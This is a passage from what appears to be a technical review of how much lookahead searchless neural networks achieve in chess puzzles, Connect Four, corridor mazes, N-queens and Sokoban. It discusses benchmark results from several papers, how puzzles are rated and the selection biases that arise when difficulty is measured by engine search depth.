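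One reason is that there are fewer moves to consider. The last move of a mate is always a check, and the earlier ones often are too, because a quiet move gives the defender time to escape. Suppose White has 35 legal moves and three of them are checks. If the answer is a check, a player who picks a check at random will be right a third of the time, compared with about 3% for a player who picks any legal move at random. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 hard puzzles that the older Leela network solved in its middle layers but got wrong in its final output. The right first move was a check in 76.9% of them and a capture in 77.9%. Only 45.6% of the puzzles ended in checkmate, so these figures are not for mates alone.

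Checks also limit the defender, who has to move the king, block the check or capture the checking piece. When the defender has only one or two legal replies, there are fewer that could refute a plausible attacking move.

The same mating patterns also recur across many games. Suppose White has a queen on c4 and a knight on f7, and Black has a king on g8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White moves the knight to h6, giving check with both the knight and the queen, and Black's king must go to h8. White then moves the queen to g8, where the rook must capture it, and the knight returns to f7 with checkmate because Black's own pieces block every escape. This smothered mate takes five plies, and many club players know it by heart, as they do the back-rank mate.

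Sacrifices can be part of a pattern too. In one test puzzle, White can win an undefended rook immediately. Razlighi and colleagues' image model instead offers the queen on f7, driving the king into the corner, and then offers it again on f8. Black's rook has to capture it, and White's rook recaptures with checkmate. The model gets every move right. Familiarity may explain some of this apparent deep calculation, because giving up a queen to open the back rank for a rook is a well-known idea and three million training puzzles would contain many examples. Tests that compare the models with retrieval from their training data could show how much it explains.

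Crude rules do not fully explain the results, however. On 1,001 puzzles that Lichess tags as sacrifices, the rule of playing a mate, a capture or a check finds 26.8% of the first moves, while the video model finds 55.6%. In another position, every knight move gives check but only one wins. The image model puts 81% of its probability on the winning move when Razlighi and colleagues use it to score all the legal moves. If the models rely on rules of thumb, those rules must depend on where the other pieces stand.

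### A test with quiet first moves

Neither mate table separates puzzles that start with a check from those that start with a quiet move, though doing so would be a simple improvement. If a network's accuracy on mates in three depended mainly on the first move being forcing, it should drop sharply on puzzles that start with a quiet move, even though the mate is the same number of plies away.

Composed mate problems would be a harder test. Their composers usually avoid a check or capture on the first move and make sure that only one first move works. In a typical composed mate in two, White makes a quiet move and Black has many replies, each of which allows checkmate. These problems are only three plies deep, so a full-width three-ply search solves every one. A network that depends on checks and familiar patterns should do much worse on them than on ordinary mates in two, and perhaps worse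 than on Lichess mates in four.

Without search, Leela's policy network would have failed the corrected Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position, because it ranked a knight capture above the winning check. But this is only one example, and the solution's first move is not quiet.

Composed positions also tend to look unlike positions from real games. A network might fail on them because the arrangement of pieces is strange, even if it could calculate three plies in a normal position. Comparing composed mates in two with composed mates in three would help control for this, since both kinds look strange. A network that worked like a three-ply search would solve the mates in two and fail on most of the mates in three.

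## Searchless transformers on rated puzzles

Researchers who test searchless networks on puzzles of all kinds, not only forced mates, usually sort the puzzles by rating. The best-known such test is in the 2024 paper by Ruoss and colleagues that started the recent work on large searchless transformers.

### Training on 15 billion Stockfish estimates

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from ten million human games on Lichess. Stockfish 16 then estimated the player's winning chances after each legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

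Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them with a formula from Lichess:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368208 × centipawns</sup>)

A one-pawn advantage counts as a 59% chance of winning and a five-pawn advantage as 86%. Any forced mate counts as 100%, whether it takes one move or ten. The network is trained to predict which of 128 equal bins on this scale a given position and move falls into. A move's score is the average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and the program plays the legal move with the highest score.

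This resembles a one-ply search with a learned evaluation function, except that the program never makes the move on the board. The network receives the current position and the name of the move, such as "e2e4", and must compute internally what the move changes. This extra step seems to have little effect on playing strength. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on equal amounts of data, a network that scored moves played as well as one that scored the resulting positions, within the margin of error. A network trained only to copy Stockfish's best move was about 250 Elo points weaker, probably because its training data lacked estimates for the other moves.

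### Scores on 10,000 puzzles

The test set has 10,000 Lichess puzzles rated from 399 to 2867, and each score is the percentage of puzzles for which the program got the whole line right. The Elo ratings come from a tournament among the programs.

| Player | Search during play | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | One ply | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 56.1% | 1777 |
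| AlphaZero, value network | One ply | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network | None | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, value network | One ply | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 100.0% | 2935 |

Stockfish scored highest in every rating band, followed by Leela, AlphaZero and the searchless network.

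These comparisons don't give the network an equivalent search depth. Stockfish had no depth limit, only a time limit of 50 milliseconds per legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Leela and AlphaZero were limited to 400 simulations (rounds of Monte Carlo tree search), which has no fixed depth either. The numbers of puzzles solved by the searchless network and the full AlphaZero program differ by only 20, which could easily be chance, yet AlphaZero is 171 Elo points stronger.

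Many of the puzzles are also fairly easy. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, solved 66.5% of the puzzles when given the game's preceding moves.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), of the Leela team, later tested a 243-million-parameter transformer on the same puzzles in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. Its policy solved 93.5% of them with a single pass through the network per position, using about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, which runs once for each legal move. Monroe and Chalmers also give 93.5% for that network instead of 95.4%, possibly from an earlier version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper.

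*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the Leela design that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts which squares exchange information to suit the position. The design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's playing strength. BT4, the network from the tests on forced mates, uses this design. Miłosz and colleagues found that its policy solves 93.5% of the 10,000 puzzles.

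### What one ply adds

Three of these networks have both a policy and a value output, so comparing the two shows what a single ply of search adds. Monroe and Chalmers' network solved 93.5% of the puzzles by policy and 97.6% by value, a method they describe as "emulating a search of depth 1". The extra ply reduced the policy's failures by roughly 60% in all three networks.

The comparison tests more than lookahead, because the two outputs learned from different targets and the value player runs the network 20 or 30 times per position. Forced mates would be a better test. If a network already worked like a three-ply search, an extra ply should help very little on mates in three, because four plies are still too few.

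### More layers and longer Stockfish searches

If a network used its layers to work through a position ply by ply, adding layers should help it solve deeper puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues' three main networks allow a rough check. The two smaller networks both have eight layers, but the second is four times as wide, so it uses four times as many numbers to represent each part of its input. The first solved 88.9% of the puzzles and the second 94.5%. The largest network is as wide as the second but has twice as many layers, and it solved 95.4%. Widening the network therefore removed half of the failures, while doubling the layers removed about a sixth of the rest.

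In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed:

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The test used 1,000 puzzles, so the margin of error is about 2.5 points, and the differences between the last three networks could be due to chance. Very shallow networks clearly do worse, but the drop from two layers to four does not fit any simple account of lookahead and may come from a bad training run. The totals also combine shallow and deep puzzles, so an improvement limited to the deepest puzzles might not show up in them.

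Training on estimates from longer Stockfish searches, which look further ahead, did not improve puzzle solving either. A small network trained on 50-millisecond estimates solved 84.0% of the 1,000 puzzles, and one trained on half-second estimates solved 83.3%.

### What a puzzle rating measures

A puzzle's rating rises when people fail it. They may fail because the solution is long, but also because the pattern is rare, because a check looks more tempting than the quiet correct move, or because they answer too quickly.

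A puzzle with a longer solution gets a higher rating even if none of its moves is harder, because one wrong move loses the attempt. On the Elo scale, a player with rating P solves a puzzle with rating R with probability 1/(1 + 10<sup>(R − P)/400</sup>). Suppose players rated 1500 have a 70% chance of finding each move. A one-move puzzle would then be rated about 1353. The same players would solve a three-move puzzle only 34.3% of the time, so its rating would be about 1613. The two extra moves add 260 points, although each is as easy as the first. Lichess uses a refinement of Elo called Glicko-2, but the effect is the same.

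Sorting by rating can also hide a sharp depth limit. For example, 90, 70, 50 and 30% of the puzzles in four rating bands might need at most three plies. A full-width three-ply search that also solves 30% of the deeper puzzles by chance would then solve 93, 79, 65 and 51% of the four bands. Its accuracy would fall steadily with rating, even though it never searches past three plies.

BT4 struggles with puzzles that people find hard. Miłosz and colleagues report that it solves 93.9% of 100,000 ordinary puzzles but only 60.0% of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. In the larger set, the puzzles it solves have an average rating of 1429, and those it fails average 2190. Stockfish solved nearly all of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles, so a puzzle's difficulty for people matters much less to a long search. BT4's failures could come from long solutions, unfamiliar patterns or both, because either can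 give a puzzle a high rating.

### Solution length and the scoring rule

Grouping puzzles by solution length seems closer to required depth, but the result depends heavily on the scoring rule. The video model of Razlighi and colleagues shows this clearly:

| Moves the solver must find | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution found | 92.2% | 49.4% | 25.8% | 12.3% |

The model's first-move accuracy is almost the same in the last two groups (57.4% and 57.1%), although the scores above make it seem barely able to look ahead beyond the first move or two.

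The flat first-move scores do not rule out a depth limit. A search that stopped before five plies could do equally well on both groups if it had to guess on every puzzle. But about 57% of its guesses would have to be correct, well above the 38.0% scored on the whole test set by the rule of playing a mate, a capture or a check.

The scoring rule also matters for BT4's results on forced mates. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Miłosz and colleagues stated their rule: the network had to keep a forced mate at every move, and any move that did so earned credit. They also gave the network the earlier moves of the game as extra input. For mates in five, they used only puzzles in which the mate takes exactly five moves.

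| | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, measured | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| First move, estimated | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

Each estimate in the second row is a score divided by the score for mates one move shorter, as with the estimates from Lin and colleagues' figures.

Under these rules, BT4 missed about 12 of 20,000 mates in one, compared with about 80 in Lin and colleagues' test. The more generous scoring and the extra input probably explain most of the difference. BT4's errors on mates in one are therefore weaker evidence against an exact search than they first appeared.

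The results on longer mates no longer fit a three-ply search with a high guess rate, because the estimated first-move accuracy keeps falling as the mates get longer. A three-ply search that matched BT4 on mates in three would complete 85.7% of mates in four and 79.4% of mates in five, but Miłosz and colleagues measured 77.2% and 58.0%. A selective search or weaker recognition of long mates is a likelier explanation.

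### Better puzzle scores without stronger play

A network that learns through training to look further ahead should improve at ordinary games as well as puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues continued training BT4 in several ways, then measured its performance at both.

In their self-play experiments, the version with the highest puzzle score had an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over many moves. It solved 94.90% of the 100,000 puzzles, a gain of 1.05 percentage points, but its measured playing strength fell by 5.8 Elo points, which is within the margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original BT4, it won 331 and lost 346. With a much larger bonus, the network still solved 83.1% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games.

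The version trained only on puzzles improved far more, from 60.0% to 68.0% on those rated 2400 or higher, but lost 258 Elo points. Miłosz and colleagues blame the loss on training on positions the network would not reach in its own games. Another possible reason is that a puzzle always has a winning move, so training on puzzles alone may encourage sacrifices and other forcing moves that fail in most positions. Either way, a higher puzzle score is weak evidence that a network looks further ahead.

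Playing strength can also mislead. Ruoss and colleagues call their largest network grandmaster-level because it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people. It reached only 2299 against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster", partly because nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where human opponents have more time to calculate.

The network also had some help from search in its games. If it gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, Stockfish checked the position and, if its evaluation agreed, chose one of those moves. Ruoss and colleagues added this step because the network had learned to value all forced mates equally, so it sometimes switched between different ways of winning without finishing the game.

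Strong human players who reviewed the network's games found that most of its losses to other programs resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn on h3. White then advanced a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and let White's queen capture it on the next move. That capture comes on the fourth ply, so even a simple search that counts pieces could find it.

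## Accuracy grouped by the search depth a solver needs

Razlighi and colleagues also grouped their image and video models' results by first-solving depth, the shallowest depth setting at which an engine plays the answer. This is probably the most direct measurement so far of how a searchless network's accuracy changes with required depth.

Stockfish 19 searched each of the 10,000 test puzzles to a depth of at most 30. It never played the answer to seven of them, so these were excluded. Six of the seven are mates in one where a second mate is just as good. The table gives the percentage of first moves that each player found.

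| First-solving depth | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–9 | 10–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 7,748 | 1,246 | 537 | 317 | 145 |
| Video model | 69.2 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| Image model | 67.8 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 37.9 | 39.3 |
| Mate, else capture, else check | 42.3 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| Legal move picked at random | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Copying from similar positions | 29.2 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 15.9 |

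Both models do much worse once Stockfish needs more than depth 1. After that, the video model's accuracy changes little. It finds 44.8% of the answers that Stockfish finds only at depth 10 or beyond, but that group has only 145 puzzles and a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the small rise at the end is probably noise. Razlighi and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not keep falling between depths 2 and 30. This fits the video model better than the image model, whose accuracy falls from 48.0% at depths 2–3 to 38.3% at depth 6 or more, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

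The video model loses about a third of its accuracy between the first two groups, then stays fairly level. The copying rule, which plays the most common move among the 16 most similar training positions, also loses about a third there, though it doesn't look ahead at all. The drop more likely comes from the kind of puzzle that Stockfish solves at depth 1, where the answer tends to be a move that looks good immediately. Such moves are easier for almost any player. A depth-limited search would produce roughly the video model's pattern only if it also made many mistakes within its range and good guesses beyond it.

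### Deep puzzles are also hard for people

The puzzles at depth 6 or more have an average rating of 2232, compared with 1649 for the others. The video model finds the first move in 42.2% of these deep puzzles and about 65% of the rest, a gap of 23 points. When Razlighi and colleagues compared puzzles within the same rating band, the gap shrank to 2.4 points. For the image model, it shrank from about 25 points to 8.3.

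The video model does about equally badly on deep puzzles and on shallow ones that people find just as hard. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because depth itself raises ratings. A shallow puzzle rated 2200 must be hard for some other reason, such as a very unnatural first move, and that may also make it hard for the network. The 2.4-point difference may therefore understate the effect of depth.

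The depths in the table are also engine settings, which differ from the number of plies searched. In games described in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), Stockfish examined an average of 137 positions per move at depth 3 and 338 at depth 5. With 35 legal moves per position and perfect alpha-beta pruning, a full-width search would still have to score about 1,260 final positions at three plies and 44,000 at five. Stockfish skips nearly all of these and searches a few lines more deeply.

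When Stockfish finds an answer early by accident, the puzzle goes into a shallower group. The shallow groups may therefore include some puzzles that really need a long search, while the deepest group includes none that Stockfish solved early.

Even so, the deepest group may be less deep than it sounds. When Razlighi and colleagues had Stockfish score every legal move at depth 12, its top choice was correct on 99.8% of the test puzzles, all but about 20. Either most of the 145 puzzles in the deepest group are near the low end of its depth range, or Stockfish finds answers at a shallower depth when it has to score every move.

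### What the labelling engine would score

The labels also determine much of Stockfish's accuracy curve. At depth 1, it solves every puzzle in the first group and, by definition, none of the others.

| Player | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–9 | 10–30 | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Stockfish, depth 3 | ≤ 100 | ≤ 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ≤ 89.9 |
| Video model | 69.2 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 41.0 | 44.8 | 63.9 |

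The scores at depth 3 are upper limits because the engine may have dropped an answer that it preferred at a shallower depth.

The video model solves fewer puzzles overall than Stockfish at depth 1, and its accuracy varies very differently with the depth needed. It misses about 2,390 puzzles that Stockfish solves at depth 1, but solves about 1,020 of the 2,245 that Stockfish solves only at greater depths.

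These counts make it unlikely that the video model is a noisy copy of Stockfish at depth 1. A copy that played Stockfish's move 69.2% of the time, whatever the puzzle, would solve at most 30.8% of the 2,245 puzzles where Stockfish's move is wrong, even if all its other moves were correct. The video model solves 45.6% of them. A copy could match that if it departed from Stockfish much more often on the puzzles Stockfish gets wrong, but then copying would no longer explain much about the model's results.

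A searchless network can do at least as well as Stockfish at depth 1. Razlighi and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier, which reads the board through a ready-made image-recognition network and scores every pair of squares as a possible move. After eight passes over one million puzzles, it found 78.5% of the first moves in the test set, about one percentage point more than Stockfish at depth 1. They did not break this score down by depth.

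### The selection problem

In the deepest group, the video model scores 44.8% and Stockfish at depth 1 scores 0%. This gap is weak evidence that the model looks further ahead, because a puzzle is in the group only if Stockfish failed it at every depth from 1 to 9. Stockfish at depth 9 therefore also scores 0%, while a player that picks legal moves at random, with no search, scores 5.1%.

Any player other than the solver that defines these groups has an advantage in them, even if its search is just as shallow. Suppose engines A and B both search one ply but judge positions differently. Each solves 775 of 1,000 puzzles, and both fail the same 135. Each engine then solves 90 of the 225 puzzles that the other fails. If a researcher labels the puzzles A solves "shallow" and the ones it fails "deep", B solves 88% of the shallow puzzles and 40% of the deep ones. If B supplies the labels instead,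 A gets the same scores. In both cases, the engine that didn't supply the labels wrongly appears to search more than one ply.

The same problem arises whenever researchers choose test positions because one player fails on them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), for example, uses puzzles on which a very small network gives the solution a low probability, so that network is bound to do badly on them. The choice of positions can also change rankings. In *Diversifying AI*, a version of AlphaZero beats Stockfish 8 on three sets of unusually difficult positions, while the conventional engines do much better on two sets whose solutions Stockfish had confirmed.

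The simple rules in the table give a fairer comparison, because nobody used their failures to sort the puzzles. The video model beats the rule of playing a mate, a capture or a check by 27 points in the first group and by 21 in the last, so it keeps most of its lead. It also leads on 699 sacrifice puzzles where the first move gives up material, which should mislead a shallow player that prefers to win material. The video model finds 52.6% of the answers there, the image model 48.2%, and none of the simple rules more than 26.6%. But these rules are far cruder than a good engine's evaluation function, so beating them doesn't show that the models would beat a strong player that searches only one ply.

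### A fairer test with two engines

A fair comparison would label the puzzles with one engine, such as Stockfish, and test another, such as Crafty, at fixed depths of 1, 2, 3 and so on alongside the network. If Crafty at some shallow depth scored about 69% in the first group and 45% in the others, the network's curve would not distinguish it from a shallow search. If Crafty scored well below 45% on the deep puzzles at every shallow depth, a difference in judgement would be a less convincing explanation of the network's success there. Swapping the engines' roles would show how much the result depends on which engine labels the puzzles.

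No one seems to have published this comparison, though the older computer-chess literature is large and may contain one. The closest is a calibration test by Mészáros and colleagues, who ran Stockfish 17 on 1,000 Lichess puzzles with unusual material, such as three white queens. Stockfish found 97.2% of the first moves at depth 10 and 99.4% at depth 30. Lichess had used earlier versions of Stockfish to verify the answers, so this was close to testing the engine against itself. The test also started too deep, since Stockfish missed only 28 first moves at depth 10.

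Their searchless transformer chose the same move as Stockfish on about 68% of these puzzles at every engine depth tested. In 100 ordinary positions, it agreed with Stockfish 42 times at depth 10 and 57 times at depth 20. A network that imitated a shallow search should agree most with a shallow search, but this one agreed more at depth 20. This evidence is limited because the network learned from searches lasting about 1.5 seconds per position, the sample is small, and the test left out depths below 10, where the comparison would be most useful.

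Other researchers have limited the number of positions an engine may examine rather than its search depth. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a policy network without search scored 44% in 100 games against Stockfish 13 when Stockfish examined 1,000 positions per move, and 27% when it examined 2,000. Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela's engine between 1 and 2,048 positions per puzzle. Either method could produce a comparison curve, but neither group sorted its results by the search depth required.

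### Critical points in an engine's search

To score puzzles for counter-intuitiveness, Feng and colleagues looked for a "critical point" in Stockfish's search. They tried two definitions. One is the point where Stockfish's top move first matches the one from its longest search. The other is the point where its evaluation of that move first comes close to the final value. They measured both in depth, positions searched and time.

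The measures were compared on 125 positions, 60 of them counter-intuitive, by how well each ranked those 60 ahead of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The depth at which Stockfish first prefers the final move scored 0.74, counting positions scored 0.64, and time scored 0.63. The depth at which the evaluation settles scored only 0.45. The choice of engine also mattered, since the first point at which AlphaZero prefers its final move scored 0.50.

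The most successful measure is almost identical to first-solving depth, and it succeeded because it identifies moves that look wrong. A network that does badly on puzzles with a high first-solving depth may therefore have more trouble with unnatural moves than with distant consequences. Puzzle ratings don't show which problem is greater, since the final counter-intuitiveness score, which consists mostly of this depth, had a correlation of only 0.34 with rating in about 36,000 Lichess puzzles.

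The puzzle generator also exploited the engine by producing some positions where the defender could give a series of pointless checks. These checks made the puzzles harder for the engine without making the ideas behind them any deeper. Ordinary Lichess puzzles come from real games, so they should contain fewer such positions.

### Connect Four

For some simpler tasks, a program can calculate exact distances without relying on an engine's evaluation. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. A solver can work out whether each move wins, draws or loses, and how long a forced win takes. Razlighi and colleagues trained their models on 200,000 positions and tested them on 1,000 harder ones with no immediate win or threat. In a winning position, any move that kept the win counted as correct.

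| Player's own moves to the forced win | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model keeps the win | 81.5% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 72.5% |

A simple rule wins at once if it can, otherwise blocks an immediate loss, and otherwise plays as close to the centre as possible. It scored 14 to 21 points lower than the model in every group. A win in 12 moves is 23 plies away, well beyond the reach of a shallow search, yet the model's accuracy declines only slightly.

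A player may need less lookahead than the exact distance to the win suggests. Several moves may keep the win, as six of the seven columns do in one test position. Long wins in Connect Four often depend on a square that becomes available only once the squares below it are filled. Experienced players can often tell from its row who will get that square, without playing out the moves, and a network could learn the same rule. Choosing one good move is also much easier than winning the game. The video model kept the win in 64.5% of the hard positions but converted 28.7% of won starting positions against a perfect opponent.

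### Corridors and dead ends

A maze experiment by Razlighi and colleagues has no such shortcut in its rules. The model sees a map with two mirror-image corridors, one of which is blocked by a single wall, and has to choose the open corridor on its first move. The wall is between 1 and 12 cells away. Every map has a counterpart with the wall in the opposite corridor, so a player that ignores the wall scores 50%.

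They trained a video model on 40,000 of these maps and showed it only the correct first move. It chose correctly 99.4% of the time when the wall was one cell away and 92.8% when it was two cells away. At three cells its accuracy fell to 57.8%, and from five cells on it was no better than chance. A search limited to two cells would produce almost the same drop.

However, the step depended on training. Razlighi and colleagues trained the same kind of model for longer on the same maps, and also trained one to draw the first eight moves of the route instead of only the first move.

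| Training | Wall 3 to 8 cells away | Wall 12 cells away |
|---|---|---|
| First move, original length | 54.2% | About 50% |
| First move, twice as long | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| First move, eight times as long | 100% | 100% |
| Route of eight moves, original length | 99.7% | 91.6% |

The model that drew routes also chose correctly on 87% of maps with a wall 14 cells away, six cells beyond the last move it had learned to draw.

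Their explanation is that a first move alone gives the model little information about why it is right. The model has to learn that a small mark far down one corridor determines the correct direction, and nothing in the training target connects the mark to that direction. A drawn route provides that connection one cell at a time. A longer training target isn't enough, because drawing seven extra moves that wandered away from the route did not help with walls five or more cells away. The extra decisions weren't enough by themselves either. When they trained the model on the same eight decisions as separate examples for the same number of steps, it stayed near chance on walls three to eight cells away.

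They found a similar effect with the N-queens puzzle, in which the player places one queen in each row of a board so that no two attack each other. Each test board has two free squares in the next row. One allows a full solution, while the other leads to a dead end, either immediately or after more queens are placed. As before, random guessing scores 50%.

| Training of the image model | Immediate dead end | After one more queen | After two more queens |
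|---|---|---|---|
| Next queen only | 71.7% | 62.3% | 48.5% |
| All missing queens | 90.4% | 80.2% | 58.7% |

A search that tried both squares and checked whether another queen could then be placed would solve every board in the first group. Neither model solves them all, and neither model's accuracy drops sharply at a particular distance. Training on full solutions raises accuracy at every distance, even where little lookahead is needed. Without a reported test of longer training, it is unclear whether the model trained only on the next queen would learn to handle the more distant dead ends.

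### What moves a cutoff

In the corridor task, the network had the same layers and used the same computation per move after short and long training. The original cutoff at two cells therefore reflected which walls the network had learned to use by the time training stopped, not a limit on how far it could look.

A search has a different kind of cutoff, set by how much computation it does when choosing a move. Better training of its evaluation function can improve its guesses beyond that point, but only more search can move the cutoff. Varying training and computation separately can distinguish the two kinds of cutoff. More training removed the cutoff in the corridor task. In N-queens, giving the model trained on the next queen 20 denoising steps per move instead of one did not help it detect dead ends further ahead, and its accuracy on immediate dead ends fell from 71.7% to 58.5%.

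The chess results may also depend on the amount of training data. The video model of Razlighi and colleagues found 50.5% of first moves with one million training puzzles and 63.9% with three million. They grouped results by first-solving depth only for the larger training run. Repeating that grouping at several training sizes would show whether accuracy on deep puzzles rises with accuracy on shallow ones or stalls.

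Two results give some reason to doubt that chess works like the corridors. Training the chess video model to draw the whole solution improved its first-move accuracy by 14.7 points on puzzles with one move to find, but by only 6.3 points on those with four or more. If drawing the line taught the model to look further ahead, we would expect the largest gain on the longer puzzles. The model also doesn't seem to use the line to check its first move. When Razlighi and colleagues replaced the opponent's reply in the drawing with either a refutation or a weak move, the model chose a different first move between the two versions in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles.

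Perfect accuracy at every distance can also mislead. Two image classifiers solved every corridor map after twelve passes over the training data. On new maps where the corridors met at a right angle, they scored 58.0% and 49.5%, and their routes often ran into a wall, apparently because they still chose the directions that had worked in the old layout. The video model that had learned to draw routes scored 94.0% on the new maps, so it probably learned something closer to following the corridor.

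## Sokoban: success by solution length and thinking time

The player can't pull boxes in Sokoban, so pushing one into a corner makes the level unsolvable unless the corner is a target square. A box against an unbroken outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so pushing a box there also makes the level unsolvable unless there is a target along the wall.

A program that recognises only boxes in corners as stuck could slide a box back and forth along a wall with no goal for a long time without detecting the mistake, while a program with a rule about walls would immediately reject the push that put it there. As in chess, how far ahead a player has to look depends on what it can already recognise.

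Most of the research uses Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels from DeepMind. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with a solid border.

### Moves, pushes and solver effort

*SokoBench* (2026) describes the usual notation for solutions, in which lowercase letters are walking moves and capitals are pushes. The solution "rrrrUluR" has eight moves, two of which are pushes. The player walks four squares right, pushes a box up, walks around to its left side and pushes it right.

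Counting only pushes leaves out the moves where the player just walks, but pushing a box ten squares in a straight line still counts as ten. Neither the push count nor the total move count measures how long it takes for the consequence of an irreversible push to appear. A level that needs 25 pushes may let the player place the boxes in almost any order, while one that needs eight may be lost if the first push is wrong.

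Solver effort is a third measure. A* is a search algorithm that always continues the partial solution with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used A* to find shortest solutions, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. They estimated the moves remaining by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls.

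The number of positions A* expands depends on this estimate as well as on the level. If a wall separates a box from the nearest target, the estimate is too low and A* explores many useless lines, even if the detour is obvious to a person. First-solving depth in chess has the same weakness.

### A network with memory between moves

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban by trial and error. The network received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step. The researchers didn't give it the rules or a search procedure.

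The network arranges its internal numbers in a grid that matches the board, and in each layer every square exchanges information with its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs them three times per move, so it does nine rounds of computation before each move. Because it keeps its internal state between moves, it can do 270 rounds of computation on the same problem over a 30-move solution, the median length Taufeeque and colleagues give for the ordinary training levels.

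The DRC can gain thinking time by walking around before its first push, which makes it harder to compare with a depth-limited search than the chess networks were.

### Solve rates on easier and harder levels

Guez and colleagues divided Boxoban into three difficulty groups by filtering levels through earlier networks. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from the generator. A small DRC, with its memory erased after every move, failed to solve the medium levels in ten attempts. A larger DRC also failed to solve the hard levels in ten attempts. The best networks of Guez and colleagues solved 99% of the unfiltered levels, 95% of the medium ones and 80% of the hard ones.

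These figures show how performance falls as levels get harder for similar networks. They don't show how accuracy changes with required depth, because a network can fail a level for reasons other than depth. The filtering also causes the same selection problem as using Stockfish's failures to define the deep chess puzzles.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC on unfiltered levels and compared it with a ResNet, a network that has no memory between moves. Measuring both at several stages of training makes it possible to match them on the easier levels:

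| Network and training so far | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, 100 million steps | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| ResNet, 1 billion steps | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| DRC, 500 million steps | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet, 2 billion steps | 97.9% | 59.4% |
| DRC, 2 billion steps | 99.3% | 76.6% |

In the first pair, the network with memory does no better on medium levels than the one without. In the second pair it leads by 7.2 points, but the match is imprecise because there were only 1,000 unfiltered test levels. Each 97.9% therefore has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and a difference of that size on the unfiltered levels corresponds to a difference of several points on the medium levels. The DRC learns much faster, but the way its success falls with difficulty is little evidence of whether it computes differently.

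Guez and colleagues also tested levels with more boxes than the four used in training. With seven boxes, the solve rate fell by 3.5% for the main DRC and by 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one repetition. More boxes generally mean longer solutions, so a firm limit on solution length should have caused a larger drop than the main DRC's.

None of these results break down success by solution length. The closest evidence is an artificial test by Taufeeque and colleagues, who made zig-zag levels in which the player has to push boxes through a series of long lanes. They replaced the network's final stage so it could accept boards larger than 10 by 10. The modified network solved every zig-zag level up to 15 by 15 and none that were 16 by 16 or larger.

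Success dropped sharply between the smaller and larger levels, and the network failed the larger ones however long it could compute before its first move.

### Six extra steps before the first move

Researchers give a trained network more time by repeatedly showing it the starting position and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues call each repetition a thinking step, and each step adds nine rounds of computation for the main DRC.

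Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 points. If the baseline was the 76.6% in the table, this removed about a fifth of the failures. Beyond 16 steps, success dropped slightly. Guez and colleagues had earlier found a gain of about 5% with up to ten steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), reports the 4.7-point gain for ten steps instead of six, so the number of steps is less certain than the size of the gain.

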